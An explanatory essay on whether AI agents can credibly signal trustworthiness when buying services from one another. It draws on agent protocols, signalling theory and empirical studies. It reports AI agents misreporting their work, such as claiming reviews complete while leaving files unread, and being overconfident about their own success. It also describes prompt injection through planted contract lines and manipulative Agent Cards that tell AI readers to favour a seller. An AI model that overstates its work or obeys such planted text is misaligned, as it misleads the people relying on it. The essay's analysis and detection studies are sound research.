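# Can AI agents credibly signal trustworthiness to the agents they deal with?

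## What agents need to know before they deal with each other

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment wallet, to carry out instructions for a person or a firm. Since 2025 agents have begun to hire one another. An agent can split a large job into parts, search for other agents that offer to do those parts, and pay them, often without a person approving each purchase. The two sides may come from different companies and run on different models, and neither can inspect the other's internal workings. Each advertises its own abilities and safety, so each needs to work out which of the other's claims it has reason to believe.

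A buyer agent delegates a task and pays for it, and a seller agent offers to do it. Each has an operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, collects its earnings and bears its losses. An agent has no savings or liberty of its own to lose, so any argument about incentives has to be about the operator's incentives. The operator picks the model, writes the instructions and decides how much computing to use for each answer.

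### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a company's buyer agent has to check a supply contract and needs help with the indemnification clauses, which determine who must compensate whom if something goes wrong. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) also uses contract review as an example.

A buying agent first needs to find a seller. In April 2025, Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common standard for communication between agents. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) describes three ways to find a seller under A2A: fetch the seller's description from a fixed location on the seller's own server, search a registry in which sellers list themselves, or use a list that the operator has set up by hand. The seller's side writes the whole description, a short machine-readable file called the Agent Card. Its mandatory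 fields are a name, a description, an address, a version number, the optional protocol features the agent supports, the formats it accepts and returns, and a list of skills, each with its own name and description.

The buyer agent picks a card that lists contract review and sends the task with the confidential contract attached to an agent it doesn't know.

If the seller charges through x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase launched in May 2025, its server asks for payment before it starts work. It replies to the buyer agent's request with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price, a currency and a receiving address. The buyer agent signs an authorisation for that amount and sends the request again. An intermediary called a facilitator then typically checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.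 The server sends the answer only after that, so the buyer pays before seeing it, and blockchain transfers are final by design.

In Mittal's account, the answer is clean and well organised but wrong. The seller agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up which party indemnifies which. No error message appears because nothing has technically failed, and the buyer agent copies the mistake into its own report.

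Whether the buyer agent can check the work itself depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) ranks tasks by how hard their results are to verify. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are at the easy end, where an automatic check can stand in for trust. Open-ended research is at the hard end and needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Contract review is close to the hard end. For example, someone competent has to read the indemnification clauses to be sure that a summary of them is right, and that is the work the buyer was trying to hand over.

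### What each protocol is for

A2A lets agents describe themselves and exchange tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does much the same for tools and data sources. A server publishes each tool's name, description, and input and output formats so that a model can call it. Both protocols are good at showing a caller how to make a request, but according to Mittal's comparison, neither has a field for how often the result is correct, the document length beyond which accuracy drops, the evidence behind a claim, or the date after which the claim should be rechecked. An operator can type "92% accurate" into the free-text description, but the operator of a bad agent can type the same thing.

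Vaziry and colleagues found that A2A, as of mid-2025, lacked both a trusted database in which agents could look up one another's reputation and a way to pay. x402 lets buyers pay sellers but provides no way to judge what was bought.

ERC-8004 ("Trustless Agents"), a proposed Ethereum standard, addresses the other gap. It sets up three kinds of public registry on a blockchain: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from those who say they dealt with them, and one for validation records, which are the results of checks on an agent's work, such as running the same task again. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 registered identities in August 2026. ERC-8004 is the only protocol discussed here that gives a buyer agent a place to look for evidence written by someone other than the seller. But a registry only stores entries, and whether an entry is true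 depends on who made it and what they stood to gain.

### How much trade there is

Many agent payments run on Base, a blockchain. By the third quarter of 2026, the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments there, compared with about 1,500 in mid-2025 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). But more than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents.

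Most of that traffic is not trade between independent parties. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced the source and destination of 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, made from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% moved between wallets that shared a funder or had some other strong link. Only the remaining 15% reached anyone outside the payer's own cluster. Measured in dollars, at most $20.3 million could be genuine trade, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service in the public catalogue. These two bounds are far apart partly because some of the linked wallets may belong to platforms that hold money for real customers, which the blockchain does not show.

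A separate count by the analytics firm TRM Labs had a similar result. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million in x402 payments across three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money remained. Of that half, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents rather than ordinary scripts, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. The lower figure may well be too low, because the test classifies an agent as a script if it keeps paying one service the same price.

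So agents do pay for services without a person approving each payment, but the sums are tiny. The protocols allow purchases like the contract review, but there isn't yet a busy market for them. Ling and colleagues also found two problems for a buyer agent looking for a seller. First, the main x402 catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base, but these led to just 811 receiving addresses, of which 249 had ever earned as much as $10. Two automated listing operations had produced 77% of the entries. Second, a long payment history is cheap to fake. The facilitator covers the blockchain's fees, so anyone can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost. The fees for all 136.7 million recorded payments came to about $356,000. On this evidence, a raw count of payments deserves very little weight, although Vaziry and colleagues had suggested that an agent becomes more trustworthy the more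 often others pay it.

### Four claims inside one word

To call an agent "trustworthy" is to make several claims about it, some of which can be true while others are false. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) builds on a standard definition of trust as the expectation that someone is both competent and willing to do the task. Delegating to a stranger's software adds two more claims to competence and willingness.

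Ability means whether the agent, as its operator has set it up, can review contracts correctly. Honest effort means whether it will do so on this task, for this buyer. An operator with an excellent model may route small customers to a cheaper one. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a case of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of delegating to someone whose motives differ from one's own. They think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users. But a seller agent's user is its operator, not the buyer, and the buyer does not know what the operator has told the agent to do.

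The buyer agent also needs to know about the seller's safety properties. It has handed over a confidential contract, and it needs the seller to keep the text private and to withstand prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material that an agent reads. For example, the other party to the contract could hide a line in an annex that directs any AI reviewer to report the liability terms as standard. An agent that is right 92% of the time on ordinary contracts might obey that line every time, and its record wouldn't reveal this weakness because ordinary contracts contain no such traps. A track record is even less likely to reveal leaks, because a copied document may never be discovered, whereas a wrong answer may come to light in a later dispute.

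The last claim is that the agent has an operator who will take responsibility if the review is wrong or the contract leaks. Who is responsible is often unclear even when everyone behaves well. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* finds no settled rule for who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing (the person who delegated, the platform, the company that built the model, or the merchant). On public blockchains the operator may also be anonymous. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that no platform there can suspend the agent or reverse the payment, and that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm.

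Much of the engineering effort around agent commerce goes into proving who an agent is and what it may spend, and it is easy to read too much into such proof. A digital signature on an Agent Card shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. If the card contains a false claim, the signature only shows who made it. Hu and Rong likewise point out that signing a self-description protects it in transit but does not verify that it is true.

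Proof of payment authority is even less relevant to the buyer's concern. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with PayPal and others, provides evidence that a user authorised an agent's purchase. This helps a seller who fears a disputed charge, but the buyer can't use it to judge whether the seller can read a contract, will make the effort to, or will keep it private.

Identity does help with the fourth claim, provided that the key leads to a person or company that a court can reach. In the public agent registries it often doesn't. Declaring who owns an agent is voluntary, nobody verifies the declaration, and Hodge found that most participants make none. Identity also gives test results and customer feedback a stable name to attach to, so that evidence about the other three claims can accumulate, though identity is not itself such evidence.

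### Hidden quality and hidden action

Economists distinguish two kinds of information a buyer can lack. Hidden quality is a fact that is already true before the deal and that only the seller's side can know, such as how accurate its agent is. Hidden action is something the seller's side does after the deal that the buyer can't see. Ability is mostly a problem of hidden quality, and honest effort is mostly a problem of hidden action. Safety involves both, since an agent may have a weakness from the start or its operator may later decide to keep copies of the buyer's documents.

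Hidden quality and hidden action call for different evidence. A record of past performance is evidence of hidden quality, but it is evidence about hidden action only if the seller keeps behaving as before, which is a large assumption with software. Mittal points out that an operator can swap the model behind an Agent Card overnight without changing the card. A seller agent can therefore become worse at its job overnight to save its operator money, which can't happen with a human expert such as a lawyer.

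Suppose the registry offers many contract-review agents, all with the same card. Half are reliable and give a correct review 92% of the time. The other half are unreliable and do so 55% of the time. The buyer agent can't see a seller's type, meaning whether it is reliable or unreliable. A buyer agent that picks at random gets a correct review 73.5% of the time, the average of the two rates.

The difference between reliable and unreliable sellers grows much larger when agents delegate in chains. If three sellers each handle one step, the result is right only when every step is. Assuming their errors are independent, three reliable sellers deliver a right result 78% of the time and three unreliable ones 17%.

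In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain what happens to a market when buyers know only the average quality of what is on offer. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons", will pay only what an average car is worth. That price is too low for some owners of good cars, so they keep their cars off the market. This lowers the average quality, so buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars withdraw. In the extreme case only lemons are left, even though some buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car.

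Mittal applies the argument to agents, and the contract reviewers can illustrate it. Suppose a correct review is worth $10 to the buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing. A review is then worth $9.20 on average from a reliable seller, $5.50 from an unreliable one, and $7.35 from a seller of unknown type. Suppose also that a reliable review costs $8 to produce, because it takes a strong model and several passes over the text, while an unreliable one costs $2. Buyers who can't tell the sellers apart will pay at most $7.35. Reliable sellers lose money at that price and leave, and buyers will then pay at most $5.50 for a review from those that remain. Buyers and reliable sellers miss a trade that would have benefited both, since a reliable review is worth $9.20 and costs $8 to produce.

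The market collapses only if reliable work costs more than the average price, and strong models may be cheap enough that it does not. If the reliable review cost $6, those sellers could stay in business at $7.35. No one has shown that agent markets are unravelling this way. Mittal's argument is theoretical, and the x402 records show payments but not whether the answers were right.

Hidden action would still be a problem for the buyer even if reliability were cheap. At a price of $7.35, the operator of a reliable agent earns $1.35 on each review. The operator could earn $5.35 by quietly switching to the $2 model. The agent's card and signature would stay the same, and the operator would keep its customers at least until they discovered the switch.

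## What makes a claim believable

Any seller in the registry can put "reliable contract review" on its Agent Card. The claim helps a buyer agent choose between sellers only if reliable sellers are more likely to make it than unreliable ones. Economists have worked out when that happens, both for statements anyone can make freely and for actions that require money or effort.

### Statements that cost nothing

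A message is cheap talk if it takes no resources to send, nobody can check it, and the sender faces no penalty if it is false. Most of what an operator writes on an Agent Card is cheap talk.

Cheap talk can be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what the sender says. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reports only the range in which the truth lies. The receiver learns more when their interests are closer.

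Buyers and sellers of contract reviews share some interests. A seller agent that can open only PDF files gains little by listing spreadsheets, because the job would visibly fail, so a buyer can usually believe the list of formats. Claims about accuracy are harder to believe, because an unreliable seller wants to be thought reliable just as much as a reliable one does, and wrong reviews look like right ones. Even a vague claim about accuracy is useless, since every seller would choose the most flattering version. A seller would be much more believable under what *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it.

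### Actions that cost something

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can learn about applicants whose productivity they cannot see. In Spence's example, a less productive applicant is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive one is worth 2. Education does not affect anyone's productivity, but *y* units of it cost the more productive applicant *y*/2 in money, time and effort, and cost the less productive one *y*.

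Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants stay out of school if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. More productive applicants go to school if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive turns out to be true. Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs productive people less. Without it, everyone would get the same amount of education and employers would learn nothing from it.

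The same reasoning works for contract reviewers, in dollars. Take a bigger contract than before, for which a correct review is worth $100 to the buyer. A review is then worth $92 on average from a reliable seller and $55 from an unreliable one. A seller that buyers think reliable can therefore charge $37 more than one they think unreliable. Now suppose that sellers can buy a badge, and that buyers treat anyone who has it as reliable. An operator will buy the badge if it costs less than the $37 it brings in. The badge separates the two types if

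cost to the reliable type ≤ gain in fees ≤ cost to the unreliable type.

A $20 badge that any seller can buy fails this test. Reliable and unreliable sellers would each gain $17 by buying it, so both buy it and buyers learn nothing. Once buyers notice, they go back to paying the average of $73.50, and every seller has wasted $20. A badge that costs a reliable seller $10 and an unreliable one $50 passes, because the reliable seller gains $27 by buying it and the unreliable one would lose $13.

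An exam can make a badge cost more for unreliable agents than for reliable ones. Suppose an examiner charges $8 per attempt, sets three new contracts each time and gives the badge to any agent that gets all three right. A reliable agent passes 78% of the time, so the badge costs its operator about $10 on average. An unreliable agent passes 17% of the time, so it needs about six attempts on average, which cost about $48.

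This calculation holds only if the badge is good for one contract. If a seller can show it to two buyers, the gain doubles to $74 and the $50 cost no longer deters anyone. This matters a great deal for software, because one agent can serve thousands of buyers at once. The examiner would have to either make the badge expire quickly or raise the fee in proportion to the number of contracts, which would shut out small sellers.

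A signal can also work when it costs reliable and unreliable sellers the same but earns the reliable ones more. Suppose a badge costs everyone $60, and customers leave after one contract if the work is bad but come back for a second if it is good. The badge brings a reliable seller $74 in earnings and an unreliable one $37, so only the reliable seller buys it. But this depends on customers noticing bad work, which they often can't do with contract reviews.

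### How much a buyer should believe

Few real badges perfectly separate reliable sellers from unreliable ones. Some unreliable sellers get the badge, and some reliable ones never apply. When a seller has the badge, a buyer agent can account for this by multiplying its prior odds that the seller is reliable by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a reliable seller is to have the badge as an unreliable one.

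Half of the contract reviewers are reliable, so the odds start at 1 to 1. If 90% of reliable sellers and 10% of unreliable ones have the badge, the ratio is 9, and the odds for a seller with the badge become 9 to 1. The buyer agent should then be 90% sure that the seller is reliable and pay up to $88.30 for its review. For a seller without the badge, the odds fall to 1 to 9, and the buyer should pay at most $58.70.

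Every seller has the $20 badge, trustworthy or not, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the buyer agent's estimate that the seller is trustworthy stays at 50%. The words on the Agent Card don't change that estimate either.

The starting odds matter as much as the badge. If only one seller in ten were reliable, a badge with a ratio of 9 would raise the buyer agent's confidence in a seller to just 50%. Two badges with a ratio of 3 each are as good as one with a ratio of 9, but only if unreliable sellers that pass one examiner's test are no more likely than other unreliable sellers to pass the other's. If both examiners use the same test contracts, the second badge adds little.

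### Mittal's model of advertised ability

Mittal turns the argument about agents and lemons into a formal model with five premises:

- **Trust pays.** The more reliable buyers think a seller is, the more it earns, through higher fees or more work.
- **Two types.** Sellers are either reliable or unreliable.
- **Free claims.** Any seller can make any claim at no cost, and nobody checks it.
- **A credential with unequal costs.** Sellers can obtain a credential, and it costs an unreliable seller strictly more than a reliable one.
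- **Rational play.** Sellers maximise earnings minus costs, and buyers update their beliefs correctly.

Mittal's first theorem considers the case without a credential and shows that buyers cannot use free claims to tell more accurate sellers from less accurate ones. If buyers trusted sellers that wrote "92% accurate" more than sellers that wrote "55% accurate", any seller in the lower group could change its card for free and earn more, so the difference in trust could not last. Buyers end up treating every seller as average, which in the example means right 73.5% of the time.

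Operators then stop investing in quality. If one operator pays to make its agent reliable, buyers can't tell that the agent has improved, and one seller among many does not change the average. The operator therefore earns the same fee as before and loses what it spent. No operator pays, and the average falls to 55%. This result is harsher than Akerlof's, in which good sellers leave only if the average price doesn't cover their costs, because here any cost of quality is enough to deter investment. But it assumes that operators benefit from quality only through what buyers believe. An operator that also relies on the agent in its own business would have another reason to keep it good.

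The second theorem adds the credential. Mittal writes *g* for the gain from passing as reliable, *c_H* for what the credential costs a reliable seller, and *c* for the extra cost to an unreliable seller. Separation is possible exactly when *c_H* ≤ *g* and *c* > *g* − *c_H*. An unreliable seller pays *c_H* + *c* in total, so this is the same condition as the one above, except that Mittal requires the unreliable seller to be strictly worse off if it buys the credential.

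Mittal's main text shortens the condition to *c* > *g*, which is correct only if the credential is free for reliable sellers. Otherwise the short version can go wrong in both directions, as these badges show for a gain of $37:

| Cost to reliable seller | Cost to unreliable seller | Extra cost (*c*) | Does the badge separate them? | Is *c* > *g*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $0 | No, both buy it | No |
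| $10 | $50 | $40 | Yes | Yes |
| $10 | $40 | $30 | Yes | No |
| $40 | $90 | $50 | No, neither buys it | Yes |

When a credential works, operators invest in quality again, up to *g* − *c_H* per contract, which is $27 for the $10 badge. A badge that costs honest sellers more therefore gives them less reason to invest in quality.

Separation is possible under these conditions but not guaranteed. If buyers ignore the credential, sellers have no reason to get it, and that outcome is also stable. Mittal rules it out with the intuitive criterion, a standard refinement from game theory. Under this criterion, a buyer that sees an unexpected credential should infer that the seller is reliable, because only a reliable seller could have profited from getting it. Real buyer agents may or may not reason this way.

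Mittal also ran a small simulation in which sellers repeatedly choose whether to invest and what to advertise. Half of them have invested at the start. When claims are free, almost all sellers stop investing within a few rounds, and buyers get correct work 55% of the time. With an extra cost of 1.5 times the gain, 58% of sellers invest and buyers can identify them, so buyers get correct work about 92% of the time.

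Mittal chose the 55% and 92% in the contract-review example for this simulation rather than measuring them. The simulation queried no language model and assumed that correct answers could be recognised. It confirms that the algebra is right, but it is not evidence about real agents.

Mittal's model relies heavily on the premise that a credential with unequal costs exists. Mittal shows that the market could separate sellers by type if there were such a credential for contract review, but not that there is one. Building one requires tasks with checkable answers, and Mittal concedes that a protocol may be unable to solve the problem where there are none. The model also fixes a seller's type before the seller gets the credential, but a real operator could take the exam with a strong AI model and then switch to a cheap one. Mittal wants any change of AI model to cancel earlier evidence, but operators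 fill in the version number on their own Agent Cards and can leave it unchanged.

### Expense alone is not enough

A high price alone does not make a signal believable, although people often reduce this theory to the idea that it does. When the badge costs everyone the same, both types buy it at $36 and neither buys it at $38. No price makes the badge informative unless the reliable type earns more from it than the unreliable type does.

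Biologists have argued over the same rule for decades. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that features such as the peacock's train are handicaps, which impress females because they make survival harder. He later stated this as a general law: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how this became the textbook view after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model and said it vindicated Zahavi. But in Grafen's model, each increase in display harms low-quality males more than high-quality males. That difference keeps the display honest, and the males invest in it without waste. Penn and Számadó conclude that Grafen had modelled an alternative to the handicap principle.

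*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical proof that, in both classes of model it studies, an honest signal can be free or even benefit the sender, because the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest. The proof expands an animal's payoff from signalling around the honest outcome, which splits the payoff into separate terms. The constant term is the cost of signalling honestly. The slope has to put the animal's best choice at the honest signal, and the curvature has to make any departure from it worse. In the simplest class of models, the constant has no effect on honesty, while in the other class the terms interact. The proof covers only whether an honest outcome is stable once it exists, and a population, or a market, may never reach one.

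So a badge that costs reliable sellers nothing and unreliable sellers $50 works just as well as the $10 one, and reliable sellers keep the $10. Spence noticed that signalling can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups in his education example are the same size, employers without any signal pay everyone 1.5. With the signal, less productive workers get 1, and productive workers get less than 1.5 after paying for their education. The same can happen to contract reviewers. If the badge cost reliable sellers $20 and unreliable ones $50, reliable sellers would keep $72 of their $92 fee, less than the $73.50 they would get without the badge. They would still have to buy it, because buyers would otherwise take them for unreliable. A badge for agents should therefore be expensive to fake and as cheap as possible to earn honestly.

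### How AI destroyed a signal based on effort

Before ChatGPT, a job application written for one job was a costly signal, because it took the applicant time to read the advert and respond to it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on the freelance platform Freelancer.com, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application has a price bid and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, from 0 to 18, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it.

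Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants spent about a minute and a half on a proposal, on average. Even this small effort was informative. When a given worker spent longer, the proposal was better tailored, and hired workers with better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On jobs with bids between $30 and $250, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26.

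In April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. Proposals written this way scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the button, those that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. By spring 2024 the value employers placed on tailoring had dropped from $26 to about $15. Even $15 was probably too much, because tailoring no longer predicted a five-star job. Galdin and Silbert tested this on only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as the old one. Time spent on a proposal still predicted success, but employers can't see it.

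To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out once employers had mainly bids to compare. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers. Galdin and Silbert did not observe these changes directly in the market.

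The signal failed the separating condition because AI saved the most effort for the people the signal used to screen out. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform and found that the writing tool improved weaker writers' letters the most.

AI can make it harder to judge a writer's expertise, but it does not always do so. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, asked job candidates and entrepreneurs to write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and then asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average. But evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers had ChatGPT. Among these writers, the tool helped experts more than non-experts, perhaps because weak English had been hiding what the experts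 knew.

An effort signal of this kind is unlikely to work between AI agents, because a cheap model can write a fluent proposal that refers to the buyer's contract almost as easily as a strong model can. A buyer agent should therefore give such a proposal a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Whose costs count

One objection is that software does not care about losing money, so it is unclear why a $50 badge would keep a seller agent honest.

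But the money belongs to the operator, and Mittal's model likewise puts the costs on the "provider". The theory also doesn't require the signaller to understand what it is doing. Spence points out that students need not think of their education as a signal, as long as they respond to its costs and returns. Similarly, Számadó and colleagues note that a male animal need not know his own quality, provided his display depends on his condition.

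Putting the costs on the operator limits which costs work. Operators pay an exam fee up front, so it deters even an anonymous operator who plans to disappear. Future losses deter only an operator who expects to keep operating. Mittal estimates that a seller who risks exposure stands to lose roughly δ/(1−δ) × *p* × *g*, where δ is how much the operator values next period's income relative to this period's, *p* is the chance of getting caught in each period, and *g* is the gain from a single false claim. With a δ of 0.9, a 20% chance of getting caught and a gain of $37, the loss is about $67, which exceeds the gain. But if the operator can drop the agent's identity and return under a new name, this loss falls to almost nothing.

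An operator's incentives affect its agent's behavior only as far as the operator controls the agent. If an agent learns to win customers by exaggerating, a penalty gives the operator a reason to fix the problem, but the operator has to notice it first.

Finally, an operator may be wrong about its own agent. Mittal thinks many false claims will be honest mistakes, since language models are poor judges of their own competence. An operator who sincerely believes that an unreliable agent is reliable will put down a deposit as a guarantee, and the buyer will draw the wrong conclusion. The three-contract exam works better against this mistake, because the operator pays $8 and, 83% of the time, finds out that the agent is not as good as it seemed.

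## What agents say about themselves, and whether other agents believe it

A buyer agent can get information from the seller's side by reading the Agent Card, which the operator wrote, or by asking the seller agent, which answers under the operator's instructions. Both are self-attestation, meaning an agent's or operator's own statement about the agent's abilities or safety. Such a statement can be false because the operator is lying, or because the operator or the agent is mistaken. Research on language models suggests that buyers would have to worry about mistakes even if every operator were honest.

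### What an Agent Card holds

Besides the eight mandatory fields described earlier, version 1.0 of the A2A standard gives the card six optional ones: the organisation behind the agent, a link to documentation, an icon, two fields about how callers must identify themselves, and digital signatures.

Many of the card's fields only tell the buyer's software how to connect, and a false entry there would usually make the call fail. The persuasive parts are free text, and the operator can write anything in them. They include the name, the description, the organisation's details, and each skill's description and optional tags and sample requests. The buyer agent's language model reads this text before it picks a seller. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a dishonest operator can therefore try to influence the buyer's model before the two sides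 have dealt with each other.

A signature lets a buyer agent detect that an intruder has altered a card on the seller's server, unless the intruder also stole the signing key. But it doesn't show that the operator's own claims are true.

Mittal proposes more detailed claims. For example, the card would state that the agent summarises indemnification clauses correctly about 91% of the time on a named benchmark of a stated size and date. It would also state that accuracy drops beyond roughly 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the claim expires after thirty days. Such a claim is useful because it identifies a test that someone else could run again; the number alone is as easy to make up as "reliable contract review".

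### A survey of public cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains from a March 2026 crawl for Agent Cards at the standard address. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. There are probably more A2A agents than this, because the search could not find cards in private registries or at non-standard addresses. But few operators were advertising to strangers in the standard way.

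Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, which belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent, contained ordinary marketing claims along with an instruction for any AI model reading it to recommend that agent first.

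The survey sorts manipulative cards into three families:

- **Manipulating selection.** The card tries to get itself chosen, through hidden or open instructions to the buyer's model, through boasts with no evidence behind them, or by addressing the software that checks cards.
- **Misrepresenting capabilities.** The card lists skills that the agent lacks, that don't fit its stated purpose, or that look harmless separately but allow something harmful in combination.
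- **Evading detection.** The card hides its real content or destination from automatic checks, for example with look-alike characters or a mass of irrelevant text.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then tested whether language models could spot such cards. They had one model write 260 bad cards covering all three families and asked nine others to judge them. A judge got credit for a malicious card only if it called the card malicious, not suspicious. Mistral Nemo, a small model that anyone can download, caught 25.8% of the cards, and GPT-5.5 caught 92.3%. Detection rates varied even more for boasts and unsupported performance claims, from 17% to 86%. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than most of the others, caught 57% of these.

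A judge that flags everything would catch every bad card, so false alarms matter too. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that the human readers marked as suspicious or malicious, along with 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 129 of the benign ones, so a buyer agent that relied on it would turn away almost half of the sellers with benign cards.

"Benign" here means only that the text contains no sign of manipulation. Neither the human readers nor the judges hired the agents to check whether their cards were accurate. A card that offers contract review in plain words would count as benign whether the agent was right 92% of the time or 55%. Unsupported claims can also count as manipulation under this scheme, so a reliable seller that truthfully wrote "92% accurate" would risk the same flag as an unreliable seller that copied the line. Screening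 cards can protect a buyer agent from sellers that try to control its decision, but the sellers that pass may still be unreliable.

### Does an agent know how good it is?

The buyer agent could ask the seller agent how likely it is to complete this particular contract correctly, instead of trusting the card. The answer would be useful if agents knew their own abilities and reported them honestly.

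In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't, so their estimates contained some information. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved with each step up in capability.

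Working on a task did not reliably improve the models' estimates either. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models longer programming tasks and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence gradually rose on tasks they would eventually fail.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) instead asked for estimates before the work began, and compared one strong model with two small, cheap ones on 100 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. That comparison resembles the buyer agent's problem, since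 an unreliable seller may well be running a small, cheap model.

| Study | Model | Success rate the model predicted | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, after the work | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Suvarna and colleagues, before the work | GLM-5.2 (strong) | about 86% | 73% |
| | Tmax-9B (small) | about 77% | 55% |
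| | Qwen3.5-9B (small) | about 80% | 42% |

A buyer that hired whichever of the first three models sounded most confident would have chosen Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded least often. Among the other three, the strong model's success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the weakest model's, but its predicted rate was only about 6 points higher. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

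Models exaggerate by different amounts, from 13 to 38 points in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, so a buyer can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every agent's claims. The buyer may not be able to correct for each model separately either, because an Agent Card need not name the model behind the agent.

The estimates were also poor at separating a model's good work from its bad work. A standard measure of this is how often the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored between 51% and 58% when they reviewed finished work. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so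 the model got no better at telling them apart.

Almost all of this research uses programming or other computer tasks, because software can grade them. Contract review could be harder for a model to judge, because a summary that mixes up the two parties doesn't produce an error message, as a faulty program often does.

### What agents report after the work

An agent's report on what it has just done ought to be more accurate than a forecast, because the agent has a record of its actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task much like contract review. The researchers gave twelve recent models sets of files to examine, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payment service, and asked each model for a written review that explained what it had covered. All the files together were short enough for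 each model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had been shown even one line unique to it.

In 68% of the 1,140 reviews, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The agent claimed the review was complete in 53% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. Claude Opus 5 had the best record, but 59% of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about gaps than less capable ones.

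Of all the reviews, 32% were complete. Excluding the 152 that admitted a gap raises the share to 37%, so a buyer agent should be only slightly more confident when a seller doesn't mention any unread pages. Incomplete reviews may be less common on easier jobs, because Smyth and colleagues designed the file sets to demand thorough reading after simpler ones had failed to produce the problem reliably.

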